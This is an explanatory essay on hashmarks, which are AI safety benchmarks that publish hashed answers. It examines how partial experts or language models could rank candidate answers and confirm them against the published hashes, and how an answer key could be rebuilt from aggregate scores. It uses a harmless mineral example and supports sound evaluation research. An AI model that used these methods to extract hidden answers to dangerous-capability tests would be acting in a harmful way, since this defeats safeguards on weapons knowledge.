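# Guess-resistant questions in AI safety evaluations: large answer spaces, single correct answers and the risk from partial expertise

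## Published tests with hidden answers, and the objection that they can be guessed

A question-and-answer evaluation measures what an AI model knows by scoring its replies to a fixed set of questions. AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators use such tests to find out, among other things, whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Some questions have one exact answer, so a machine can score them without human judgement. But anyone who can try answers and see which one is right may find it without having known it. A guess-resistant question is one that a guesser without the tested knowledge rarely answers correctly within a stated number of tries. Guess resistance became a practical concern in 2023, with a proposal to publish tests of dangerous knowledge but scramble the answers. Scrambling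 works only as long as nobody can guess the answers.

Evaluators like the method because it is fast and broad. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) puts hundreds of questions to a model and has software grade the replies. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that closed questions with automatic grading made up around 40% of the biological-risk tests reported by Anthropic, 50% of those reported by OpenAI and 80% of those reported by Google DeepMind. Scores have risen considerably since then. In April 2026 SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical laboratory virology. The model scored 52%, higher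 than every human expert who had taken the test.

### The trouble with a readable answer key

Researchers normally publish a test's questions and correct answers together, so that any group can run its own model and compare scores with everyone else's. This does no harm for school mathematics, but for biological weapons, as Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks*, the published file would be a compendium of the knowledge that the test's makers want to keep from spreading. It would arguably be more dangerous than the scattered literature it came from, because experts would have picked out the facts that matter and confirmed each one.

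One way around the problem is to publish only milder questions. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, at a cost of more than $200,000. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Specialists flagged anything they thought sensitive, two further experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the full set against US export-control rules. During this process, the team removed 122 biology questions and kept them private.

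The researchers used those 122 private questions to check whether the milder public ones are a fair substitute. Two openly available models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers had trained hazardous knowledge out of them. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models from early 2024 and one field. The compromise is still in use. The *Virology Capabilities Test* leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which relies on that test, treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge and makes no claim about a model's ability to carry out a biological attack.

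The other way is to keep the test private. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, includes some public chemical and biological tests, but all the tests that map directly onto harmful agents are private. Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026) lists several tests that SecureBio does not publish, including one on human pathogens.

When a test is kept secret, outsiders have to take the result on trust. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues make this complaint in *P4Bench* about private mathematics benchmarks, where the public depends on the organiser to have validated the problems, run the test properly and reported the true score. Ho and Berg had the same problem with biology evaluations. For many of the companies' unpublished evaluations, they could do little more than believe what the companies wrote. They accepted that the companies had probably left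 out some details for safety, but doubted that safety explained all the omissions.

Bricman wanted a test that anyone could run to verify how much they already know about a topic, while learning as little as possible from the test.

### Hash, salt and the hashmark protocol

The technique comes from password storage. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so a thief who copies the site's files gets only the hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from the text. It is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, except by trying inputs until one produces the right code. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

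As a harmless example, a test might ask which blue silicate of barium and titanium glows under short-wave ultraviolet light. The answer is benitoite, a rare gemstone. A hash function turns the word "benitoite" into a long string of letters and digits that looks random. Anyone who uses the same function on that word, on any computer, gets the same string, but nobody can read the word off the string or tell how many letters it had.

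Bricman adds a salt, a piece of text that is hashed together with the answer. In his scheme the salt is the question itself, which everyone can read, so the input is the full text of the question plus the word "benitoite". Without a salt, someone could hash every mineral name once, save the table and look up the answer to any mineral question in any published test. The salt prevents this by giving "benitoite" a different code under every question, so a guesser has to hash the whole list again for each one. It doesn't slow down a guesser who cares about only one question, since they can join that question to each name on their list and hash the results one by one.

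Bricman calls a test published this way a hashmark. Making one requires several experts in a field and an auditor who collects their work.

1. Each expert writes questions from their own specialty, together with the answers. They hash every answer with its question as salt and send the auditor the readable questions and the hashed answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer what they can, leave an empty answer where they are unsure, hash their answers exactly as before and send them back.
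3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered, and then every question on which the experts' hashes do not agree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, each with the hash of its answer.

A developer can now download the file, have a model answer the questions, hash each reply with its question and count the matches. Whoever knows an answer can confirm that they know it. Whoever does not sees a question and a meaningless code. (The questions themselves stay readable, which carries some danger of its own.)

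The cleverest part is probably the third step, because it lets the auditor check the quality of answers that they cannot read. Identical inputs give identical codes, so matching codes mean that the experts wrote the same thing. The check is rather crude, though, because the experts must agree on the spelling as well as the fact. If one mineralogist writes "benitoite" and another writes "Benitoite", the auditor sees two unrelated codes and throws the question out, even though both experts named the same mineral. A mistake that all the experts share would also pass the check. And the answers stay hidden from the auditor only if they are hard to guess, since the auditor, like anyone else, could encode every name on a list of minerals and look for a match.

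### Exact, and yet obscure

Changing one character of the input changes the entire hash, so near misses earn no credit. Even a model that correctly replies "the mineral is benitoite" fails unless someone strips its reply down to the bare word before hashing. A hashmark question must therefore have only one correct answer, apart from different ways of writing it, and everybody must agree beforehand on one of those ways as the canonical form. Bricman suggests using the standard name of a chemical or its SMILES string, which represents the molecule's structure as a line of characters.

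Hashing the answers excludes many of the questions evaluators like to ask. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open-ended questions, partly because people use chatbots that way and partly because a model can pass a multiple-choice test by ruling out the wrong options. The replies they collect are 100 to 400 words long. A second language model grades them against expert-written guidance, with a middle grade for partly correct answers. Two models are very unlikely to write identical replies of that length, so matching hashes would not work for grading them.

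The answer must also be hard to guess. The question and the hash function are public, so anyone can hash a candidate answer and compare it with the published code. If the answer is "yes" or "no", as Bricman notes, an attacker can hash both words and see which one matches. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four attempts, so hashing the WMDP answer key, for example, would not have hidden the answers. More generally, an attacker can work down a list of answers they think worth trying until one matches, which password security specialists call a dictionary attack. The correct answer must therefore not appear early on such lists or, better still, not appear at all.

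Bricman sums up both demands in a phrase: the answers should be "obscure, yet unambiguous".

The two halves of that phrase are harder to combine than they sound, as his own examples show. He gives the standard name of a chemical as an example of a suitably exact answer, but he also says that an attacker using a dictionary attack would try a list of the standard names of common chemicals. Both examples are apt, because names usually become standard when some body writes down the approved ones, and a guesser can use that list as a set of candidates. For instance, an international commission approves the names of minerals, so "benitoite" has one correct spelling, but anyone can download the full list of several thousand possible answers.

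Passwords are easier to protect against guessing. A website can require a longer password, and a careful user can pick twenty random characters, but someone writing a test question has to accept whatever the true answer is. Some exact answers are hard to guess because nobody has ever listed them. The SMILES string of a large and unusual molecule might be one. The main objection to hashmarks concerns how many questions have answers of that kind.

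### The objection

When the idea was discussed on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who work on AI risk, one commenter objected that the answers could be guessed. An attacker doesn't need to try every possible string of characters to break a hashmark. Someone with a little expertise can list the most likely answers, and the list can be long because computing thousands or even millions of hashes is usually feasible. The hash therefore protects the answer only if the answer is obscure and lies in a vast space of possibilities. The commenter suspected that few questions would have such a vast space and still have just one precise correct answer.

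The mineral question shows how little expertise the attack takes. Its answer space, the set of answers its wording allows, is at most the names of all known minerals. A complete beginner could hash every name on a laptop in a fraction of a second with an ordinary hash function. A student with one course in mineralogy could narrow the list to benitoite, fresnoite and a few others by recalling or quickly looking up which minerals contain barium, titanium and silicon. This is partial expertise: knowledge that rules out many candidates but does not identify the answer. The student could not have answered the question in an exam, but can find the answer in a few tries by checking guesses against the published hash.

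Confirming a guess would matter little in a test on minerals, but in a test on weapons it would defeat the purpose of hiding the answers. Someone who suspected several answers would learn which one is correct, on the authority of a panel of experts. People with half the relevant knowledge probably stand to gain the most from this confirmation, and they are also the people best able to draw up a short list of guesses.

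The objection's point about guessing is logically hard to fault, and Bricman had already conceded most of it in the paper. He discusses an attacker who uses a language model to sort candidate answers from most to least likely, and admits that the resulting confirmation would have some value to bad actors. The claim that suitable questions are rare is much weaker as stated, because the commenter offered it as an instinct, gave no data, and allowed that Bricman might have a field in mind where such questions are common.

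Bricman's reply connected the objection with the language-model attack and pointed to slow hashing, which uses a function deliberately designed to make each guess take more time and memory. In principle, this answers the claim that computing millions of hashes is feasible, because the maker of the test can choose how much time and memory a guess takes. It does not address the claim that good questions are rare. Bricman named no field where they are common, and neither side counted them.

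Bricman also argues more generally that a hashmark only has to make guessing hard enough that someone who wants the knowledge would sooner get it elsewhere. It does not have to withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. He adds that knowledge of an answer comes in degrees. Finding it by running through every combination of characters takes no knowledge of the subject, finding it from a good list of guesses takes some, and an expert finds it almost at once. On this view, a person who cracks a question in five tries had most of the knowledge already, and the hashmark gave away only the remainder. This defence seems reasonable for the student of mineralogy, but weaker where the remainder is the one fact that was holding somebody back.

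### One scored reply, or guesses that anyone can check

The objection is strong against a public answer key but much weaker against a supervised test, in which an evaluator holds the key, puts each question to the model and scores a single reply. Suppose the student has narrowed the mineral down to five names but has no idea which is right. In a supervised test, they pick one, have a one in five chance of being correct, and do not find out whether they were. With a published hash, they can try all five and identify the right name by its matching code.

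The guess budget, usually written *k*, is the number of candidates that a guesser can try on one question. A supervised test allows one guess, while published hashes allow as many as the guesser will pay to compute. The same distinction applies to language models, which can give a different answer each time someone asks. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is. Bricman warns that a model may have a low pass@1 on a hashmark and still produce many of the answers within a hundred attempts. If a developer then reported only pass@1, the figure would be accurate for the exam but would understate how many answers an attacker could extract with the same model and the published hashes.

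A test-taker may get more than one guess at a question even when the evaluator keeps the answer key private. Bricman considers a system that would disclose only how many answers were right, and shows how an attacker could exploit it. The attacker submits a full set of answers, notes the total, changes one answer and submits again. If the total goes down, the old answer was correct. With enough submissions, the attacker can work out the whole key. A supervised test therefore has to limit how often anyone can take it, or how much they learn from each attempt. SecureBio's published principles address what developers learn from its private tests. It does not share solutions or scoring details with them, and it reports overall statistics so that they cannot single out individual tasks. It also withholds some tasks from every outside party and compares the scores on these with the scores on the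 rest.

Supervision also guards against misreporting, a separate problem from guessing. Anyone can run a hashmark on their own model and then report a score higher or lower than the real one. Bricman acknowledges this and regards hashmarks as useful only to people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

Since 2023, supervised testing has also become easier to arrange between parties who do not trust each other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it described as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested on a confidential safety benchmark inside encrypted computer memory, so that the developer did not see the questions and the evaluators did not see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. This arrangement removes part of the reason for publishing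 hashes. However, it needs the developer's cooperation and a fair amount of engineering, whereas a hashmark needs only a download, and a small research group with its own model may have no evaluator willing to set up such a test.

A question needs far more plausible answers when a hash of the correct one is public than it does in a supervised test. In a supervised test, a guesser choosing among five plausible answers succeeds only one time in five, and with a few dozen, lucky guesses are a minor problem. With a public hash, even several thousand may be too few unless checking each guess takes a lot of computation.

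## How the chance of a correct guess depends on the candidate list

A guesser with one try and no knowledge is very unlikely to pick the correct answer from several thousand. In July 2026 the International Mineralogical Association listed 6,226 valid mineral species (IMA, 2026). A beginner who gets the question about the blue silicate of barium and titanium has no reason to prefer one of those names over another, so a single guess has a 1 in 6,226 chance of being right, or about 0.016%.

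If the guesser crosses off each name that fails, every guess adds the same amount to the chance of success. The second guess is needed only if the first was wrong, which has a probability of 6,225 in 6,226, and it then has a 1 in 6,225 chance of being right. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 6,226, and the same holds for every later guess. So *k* guesses from *N* equally likely candidates succeed with probability *k*/*N*. The beginner's chance of naming the mineral is 0.16% with ten guesses, 1.6% with a hundred and 50% with 3,113.

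A guesser who knows enough chemistry to cut the list to 60 names succeeds 1.7% of the time with one guess and 16.7% with ten, about a hundred times better than the beginner. But a person who shortens a list may remove the right answer. If the shortened list contains the right answer with probability *c*, the chance of success becomes *ck*/*N*. With *c* at 90%, ten guesses from the 60 names succeed 15% of the time, and trying all 60 succeeds 90% of the time.

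Shortening the list can help a guesser even when it is done carelessly. If the right name survives the cut only one time in ten, ten guesses still succeed 1.7% of the time. This is ten times the beginner's rate, because the shorter list multiplies the chances by about a hundred while the carelessness divides them by ten. With a published hash, the guesser can also recover from a bad cut. If none of the 60 names matches, they know the answer is among the names they discarded and can go back to check those.

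### When some candidates are likelier than others

People who can cut a list to 60 names will rarely think all 60 equally likely. A sensible guesser tries the most likely name first, then the next most likely, and so on. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th most likely candidate, the chance of success within *k* guesses is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ. When all *N* candidates are equally likely, this is again *k*/*N*.

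Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, a doctoral thesis on passwords and similar secrets, gives an example that is easily adapted to minerals. Suppose a student gives benitoite a probability of 25%, two other names 10% each, and eleven more names 5% each. The student's first guess succeeds 25% of the time, and the first four succeed 50% of the time. Four guesses would do equally well on a list of eight equally likely names, although the student's list has fourteen.

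Real secrets can be far more unevenly distributed than this. Three guesses at a random four-digit code succeed 0.03% of the time, since there are 10,000 possible codes. Bonneau analysed 204,508 codes that people had chosen to lock an iPhone app, which the app's developer had published. The code 1234 alone made up 4.3% of them, and the three most popular codes made up 9.2%. A larger space of possible secrets does not necessarily help. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau counted the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo! users, who could choose from a practically unlimited number of strings, and found that 1.08% of them had picked the same one.

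A simple example separates the effect of the list's length from the effect of how probability is spread across the candidates. Suppose the *i*-th candidate has a probability proportional to 1/*i*, so the second is half as likely as the first and the third is a third as likely. Each candidate's probability is then 1/*i* divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. For 6,000 candidates, roughly the number of minerals, that sum is about 9.28. The first ten terms add up to 2.93, so guessing the ten most likely candidates succeeds with probability 2.93/9.28, or about 32%. With 600,000 candidates, the sum grows only to 13.88, and ten guesses still succeed about 21% of the time.

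| Guesses | 6,000 equally likely | 600,000 equally likely | 6,000, falling as 1/*i* | 600,000, falling as 1/*i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017% | 0.00017% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.0017% | 32% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.017% | 56% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.17% | 81% | 54% |

If all candidates are equally likely, lengthening the list from 6,000 to 600,000 names divides the guesser's chance of being right by a hundred. If the probabilities fall as 1/*i*, where *i* is a candidate's rank, the chance drops by only about a third, because the added names are the least likely ones and the guesser would not pick them anyway. A test maker therefore learns rather little about how guessable a question is by only counting the possible answers.

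This depends on how steeply the probabilities fall, and nobody has shown that 1/*i*, a standard rough description of how often people use different words, is the right curve for exam questions. With a gentler slope, where the *i*-th candidate has a probability proportional to 1 over the square root of *i*, ten guesses succeed 3.3% of the time among 6,000 candidates and 0.32% of the time among 600,000. Making the list 100 times longer therefore cuts the chance of success about tenfold, compared with 100-fold if all candidates were equally likely. The shape of the distribution can matter more than the length of the list, but a test maker can't assume this always holds.

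The sums also assume that the guesser has the order right. With a bad ordering, the chance of success is the sum of the true probabilities of whichever candidates the guesser tries first, and those may be small. Bonneau measured this effect with passwords. The 1,000 passwords most popular with French-speaking Yahoo! users opened 10% of French speakers' accounts, while the 1,000 most popular with Vietnamese speakers, the worst substitute he found among eleven languages, opened 2.1%. The penalty was larger for four-digit codes. An attacker who wanted a tenth of the iPhone codes, and took the order from digits that people had put in their passwords, needed roughly ten times as much effort as one with the right order. Even so, an attacker with the wrong language's password list did far better than one trying strings at random. A rough idea of which answers are likely therefore helps a guesser,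 and partial expertise more or less provides one.

### Measuring how guessable a question is

Several measures sum up a list of probabilities in one number, but the two best known are poor guides to the chance of a correct guess.

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. For *N* equally likely candidates it equals log₂ *N*, or 12.6 bits for the 6,226 minerals. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a person needs to find the answer if they may ask about whole groups of candidates at once. A person allowed to ask "Is it in the first half of the list?" could find any mineral in at most 13 questions. But a published hash lets a guesser test only one candidate at a time, which takes about 3,100 guesses on average if all the minerals are equally likely.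 Bonneau therefore finds no direct link between Shannon entropy and the difficulty of this kind of guessing.

The average number of guesses does describe guessing, but it assumes a guesser who never gives up. It is calculated by multiplying each candidate's place in the order by its probability and adding up the results. Bonneau uses the example of RockYou, a gaming website from which hackers stole 32 million passwords. At least twenty of its users appear to have chosen long random strings that no computer could find by trial. Those passwords alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, a number with 32 digits, however weak the other passwords are. Yet trying the password 123456 would have opened nearly 0.9% of the accounts at the first attempt.

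Both measures can overstate how hard a single mineral question is to guess. Suppose a guesser gives one name a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 6,225. The Shannon entropy is 7.3 bits, the same as for a list of about 158 equally likely names, and the average number of guesses is more than 1,500. A test maker relying on either figure might well publish the question, even though the first guess would be right half the time. Bonneau proves that this gap has no limit. For any success rate below 100%, there is a list that scores as hard as one likes on either measure, yet lets a guesser reach that rate almost at once.

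Min-entropy avoids this because it depends only on *p*₁, the probability of the most likely candidate. It is defined as −log₂ *p*₁, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits, and each further bit halves the chance that the first guess is right. It is the natural measure for a supervised test, where the guesser gives one reply. It is also cautious, because no list is easier to guess, by any of the measures here, than a list of equally likely candidates with the same min-entropy. But it ignores how probability is spread over the other candidates, so two questions can have the same min-entropy even if ten guesses would nearly always find the answer to one and hardly ever the answer to the other.

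When the number of guesses, *k*, is known, the obvious remedy is to quote the success rate after *k* guesses, which is the sum of the first *k* probabilities. A definition of guess resistance needs this figure, which depends on an assumption about what the guesser knows.

Bonneau's own measure, alpha-guesswork, is meant for an attacker who faces many secrets and is content to find a certain share of them, written α. Let *m* be the smallest number of guesses whose combined success rate reaches α, and let *s* be the success rate that *m* guesses actually achieve, which may be slightly higher than α. The attacker makes up to *m* guesses at each secret, stops as soon as one works, and moves on after *m* failures. The alpha-guesswork is the average number of guesses this takes per secret:

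*G*(α) = 1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + … + *m*·*p*ₘ + *m*·(1 − *s*)

The last term counts the guesses wasted on secrets that the attacker abandons. For the student of mineralogy, *m* is four when α is one half. The student succeeds on the first guess 25% of the time, on the second 10%, on the third 10% and on the fourth 5%. All four guesses fail the remaining 50% of the time. The average is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 2, or 2.95 guesses per question.

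Giving up early saves more guesses on a longer list. With 6,000 candidates and probabilities falling as 1/*i*, a guesser who wants every answer needs an average of 647 guesses per question. One who wants only half the answers tries at most 58 candidates per question and averages about 35. In *The science of password guessing*, a plain-language account of the work, Bonneau describes the two older measures as the ends of this scale. Setting α to one gives the average number of guesses for an attacker who never quits, and setting it to zero corresponds to min-entropy, for an attacker interested only in the weakest targets.

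He also proves that no single value of α suits every purpose. An attacker may easily guess a tenth of a set of secrets but have no realistic chance of guessing half. He therefore recommends plotting the difficulty for all values of α. For most published tests, the success rate at the stated guess budget is probably enough. Alpha-guesswork becomes useful when each guess uses some of the attacker's resources and the evaluator wants to estimate the total an attack would require.

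### What people's security questions show

Nobody appears to have published such probabilities for exam questions, but they can be estimated for another kind of short, exact answer from data that websites have collected. Many sites used to ask users who had forgotten a password for a favourite food or a city of birth. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) analysed hundreds of millions of these answers from Google users. Each group they analysed separately contained more than 100,000 answers, so their figures for the most popular answers should be reliable.

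Security questions can be easy to guess even when they have many possible answers. There are thousands of dishes, but Bursztein and Caron (2015) reported in *New Research*, on Google's security blog, that the single guess "pizza" matched an English speaker's favourite food 19.7% of the time. There are many more cities than dishes, but ten guesses at a Korean speaker's city of birth succeeded 39% of the time. If ten thousand cities had been equally likely, ten guesses would have succeeded 0.1% of the time. The Google data are private, but *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) reports that 3.9 million answers leaked from a dating website confirm earlier findings of this sort.

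The answer to the same question can be much harder to guess in another population. In a further analysis, Bursztein and Caron give a ten-guess success rate of only 6.9% for city of birth. They don't say which users this covers, but the wording is the same and the set of possible cities presumably is too. The rate is lower because these users' birthplaces are less concentrated in a few cities.

Some kinds of answer are unlikely to be concentrated in a few candidates. Bonneau's figures from Yahoo! data imply that ten guesses at an English speaker's city of birth would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the name of their first school. He suggests that school names are harder to guess because the size of a primary school is limited, whereas a city can hold a large fraction of a country's population. A writer of exam questions might similarly look for a kind of answer in which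 no candidate can be much more likely than the others at the outset.

However, Google's percentage and the student's measure different things. Pizza is right for a fifth of users because a fifth of users answered pizza. The answer to the mineral question is benitoite for everyone who takes the test, so the 25% in the student's list describes the student's knowledge, and a better-informed student would give it a different probability. Google's 19.7% therefore does not imply that a fifth of exam answers could be guessed on the first try.

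For a single fixed answer, the number of guesses needed depends only on the answer's place on the guesser's list. If benitoite is fourth, the guesser will fail with three guesses and succeed with four. Bonneau faces the same problem in rating individual passwords, and one of his solutions is to rate each by its place in the guessing order. The rating then depends on whose order is used. The password "tequiero", Spanish for "I love you", was among the 100 most common in the RockYou file but more than 25 times rarer in a second leaked file that was otherwise very similar. The difficulty of guessing "benitoite" likewise depends on the list, since it may be thousands of places down an alphabetical list but near the top of a gem collector's.

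Over many questions, the chance of a correct guess can again be measured as a frequency. If a student ranks the candidates for each of 200 mineral questions, evaluators can count how often the right name comes first, or among the first ten. Those shares are comparable to Google's figures. Evaluators would have to measure them with the sort of guesser they are worried about, and the results would hold only for that sort.

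The Google study also has limited use for a test maker because account thieves can take whichever accounts are easy. Someone who wants to reconstruct half of an answer key can choose easy questions in the same way, but someone who needs one particular fact can't, so the success rate over the whole test is irrelevant to them.

Many of Google's users also lied when they answered their security questions. Every passenger's frequent flyer number should be different, yet a single guess succeeded 4.2% of the time among English speakers, according to a 2016 summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, because people who made up an answer tended to make up the same one. In a survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 37% of those who admitted to giving fake answers had hoped to make them harder to guess, but the overall effect was the opposite. A test whose answers several experts have checked shouldn't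 have this problem, so Google's results for the supposedly strongest questions are too pessimistic a guide to it. The results for questions about food and cities are more relevant, because the repeated answers there were mostly truthful. They are more useful as a lesson about method than for their exact figures, since Google's engineers could learn almost nothing about how often a guess would work by counting the possible answers.

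### One reply in a hundred

Letting a model try again greatly weakens a rule that would seem sensible for a supervised test. The rule accepts a question if someone without the tested knowledge answers it correctly no more than 1% of the time.

If each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, then *k* attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This is pass@*k* for one question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which analyses how training changes a model's reasoning, averages this over all the questions to get the score for a whole test. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 9.6% in ten attempts, about 50% in 69 and 63% in 100. Repeated guessing matters little in a supervised exam, but it matters a great deal when a hash of the answer is published, because the guesser can check all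 hundred replies against it.

Independent guesses are inefficient because they can repeat wrong answers. If a model picks at random from 100 equally likely names, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including the right one. A person who crosses off each name after trying it is certain to find the right one within 100 attempts. The difference is negligible for a few guesses and grows as the guesser tries more of the list.

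Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case of a short candidate list. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and over ten independent attempts it is right at least once 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, therefore leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@*k* study. With so few options, the score would mostly reflect how many of them the model had happened to try.

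When the 1% success rate is an average over a test, 100 attempts at each question may solve fewer than 63% of the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions. If the model has a 1% chance on every question, 100 attempts at each should produce at least one correct answer on about 63 of them. If it always gets one question right and never gets the others, the average is still 1%, but repeated attempts solve only that one question. For independent attempts, 63% is the most that an average of 1% can produce. A test maker who knows only the average therefore knows the worst case, but has to check the success rate on each question to find out how far the real figure falls below it.

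Results in mathematics suggest that repeated attempts can add noticeably fewer correct answers than the success rate of a single run would imply. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an evaluation on very hard problems, the since-superseded GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems altogether, because the second run mostly solved problems that the first had already solved. Two independent runs with a one-in-eight chance on every problem would have solved about eleven. On the wider problem set, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had already solved. Repetition doesn't help much when a model has no workable approach to a problem. It probably helps more with a question like the mineral one, where a model that has narrowed the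 answer to five names may well give all five within a few dozen attempts.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping *k* between about 2 and 32 when using pass@*k* to study reasoning, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addresses the same problem by counting an answer only when the reasoning that led to it is also correct. These remedies make sense for measuring how well a model reasons, but they don't protect a published answer key, because the attacker decides how many guesses to make and a lucky guess produces the same hash as a well-reasoned answer.

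A usable standard must therefore specify the number of guesses allowed as well as the acceptable success rate. To keep the chance of success below 1% over 100 independent attempts, each attempt may succeed only about 0.01% of the time. If all candidates are equally likely and the guesser never repeats one, the list must be at least as long as the number of guesses divided by the acceptable success rate, so a budget of a million hashes and a limit of 1% require 100 million candidates. If the probability of the *i*-th most likely answer is proportional to 1/*i*, no realistic list is long enough, because holding even ten guesses to 1% would take about 10¹²⁷ candidates. The test maker would instead have to find a question whose top answers are less probable.

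## How people and language models shorten the list

A free-response question has no listed options, so a guesser has to come up with possible answers. A guesser with partial expertise can identify what kind of thing the answer is, rule out some possibilities, and choose which of the rest to try first.

The worst mistake is to misjudge what kind of thing the answer is, because the list will then leave out the right answer. Someone who thinks the blue silicate of barium and titanium is a painter's pigment will list pigments and never consider benitoite. Once they know it is a mineral, each clue in the question removes names, and each bit of information gained halves the list. The table below starts from the 6,226 known minerals, and the later counts are round figures chosen for illustration.

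| What the guesser can apply | Names left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| It is a mineral | 6,226 | – |
| It is a silicate | 1,600 | 2.0 |
| It contains barium | 100 | 4.0 |
| It contains titanium | 25 | 2.0 |
| It is blue | 3 | 3.1 |

In this example the barium clue shortens the list most, because few silicates contain barium. A guesser who doesn't know the colours of minerals can skip the last clue and still have only 25 names to try. The question writer can't solve this by dropping clues, because several minerals would then be correct.

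Ranking the remaining names requires even less knowledge of chemistry. Benitoite is California's state gem and collectors prize it, while few people outside mineralogy have heard of fresnoite. A guesser who tries the most famous name first will be right here, even though a mineral's fame is unrelated to what the question tests.

### What people manage with a web browser

The best-known test of skilled outsiders is *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

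With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so the outsiders, at 34%, gained little from their searches. A person could get about that score by finding the answer to 12% of the questions and guessing the rest (34%), or by never finding an answer but always ruling out one wrong option (33%). Someone who does the latter has only partial expertise, but we can't tell the two cases apart by their scores.

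Two newer tests don't provide answer options. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses short-answer questions that link several facts and whose answers depend on information from 2026. Six people tried 100 questions each, using a browser but no AI assistant. They solved 22% and gave up on the others after two hours. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) cover facts published within the previous 90 days, and people needed about as much effort on them as on BrowseComp, an older set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

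Both new sets are deliberately hard, so we can infer little about ordinary exam questions from the 22%. *LiveBrowseComp* excluded any question that one of three annotators could solve within half an hour, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that all six of their test models answered correctly. Flawed questions may also have caused a few of the failures. When Wang and colleagues had people check 400 of their questions, 12% failed at least one check.

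The results also leave out how far the unsuccessful searchers got. Someone who had narrowed the answer to five names after two hours counts as a failure, just like someone with no idea, but could have found the answer by checking each name against a published hash. The 22% therefore probably underestimates what similar people could recover from a hashmark of the same difficulty.

Models did better than people on the first of these tests. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, answered 46.2% of the *EvoBrowseComp* questions with web tools and 9.0% without them.

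*LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, without web access, correctly answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions within four attempts. Some of those answers may have leaked into its training data. When models had a search tool, more than half of their queries started from their own ideas rather than from something they had just read, so they were often guessing first and then looking for confirmation.

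The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. Average success within four attempts fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. Apparently the models abandoned good guesses when they couldn't confirm them. A published hash would let them confirm a guess more reliably than a web page would. On the questions about recent facts, every model scored below 2% when guessing from memory without tools, but that protection fades as newer models learn the facts.

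### Letting a model order the candidates

Likelihood prioritization is Bricman's term for using a model to decide which answers to try first. Its two forms suit different questions.

If the guesser already has a list, such as the official list of minerals, the model can score every entry. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

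P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The guesser calculates this for all 6,226 names, sorts them and starts hashing from the top. The calculation requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can get if the model's weights are downloadable.

Asking the model to judge each name can rank the names better. The guesser shows the model the question with one proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of the reply "True". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked better than ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them, for every model and type of question tested.

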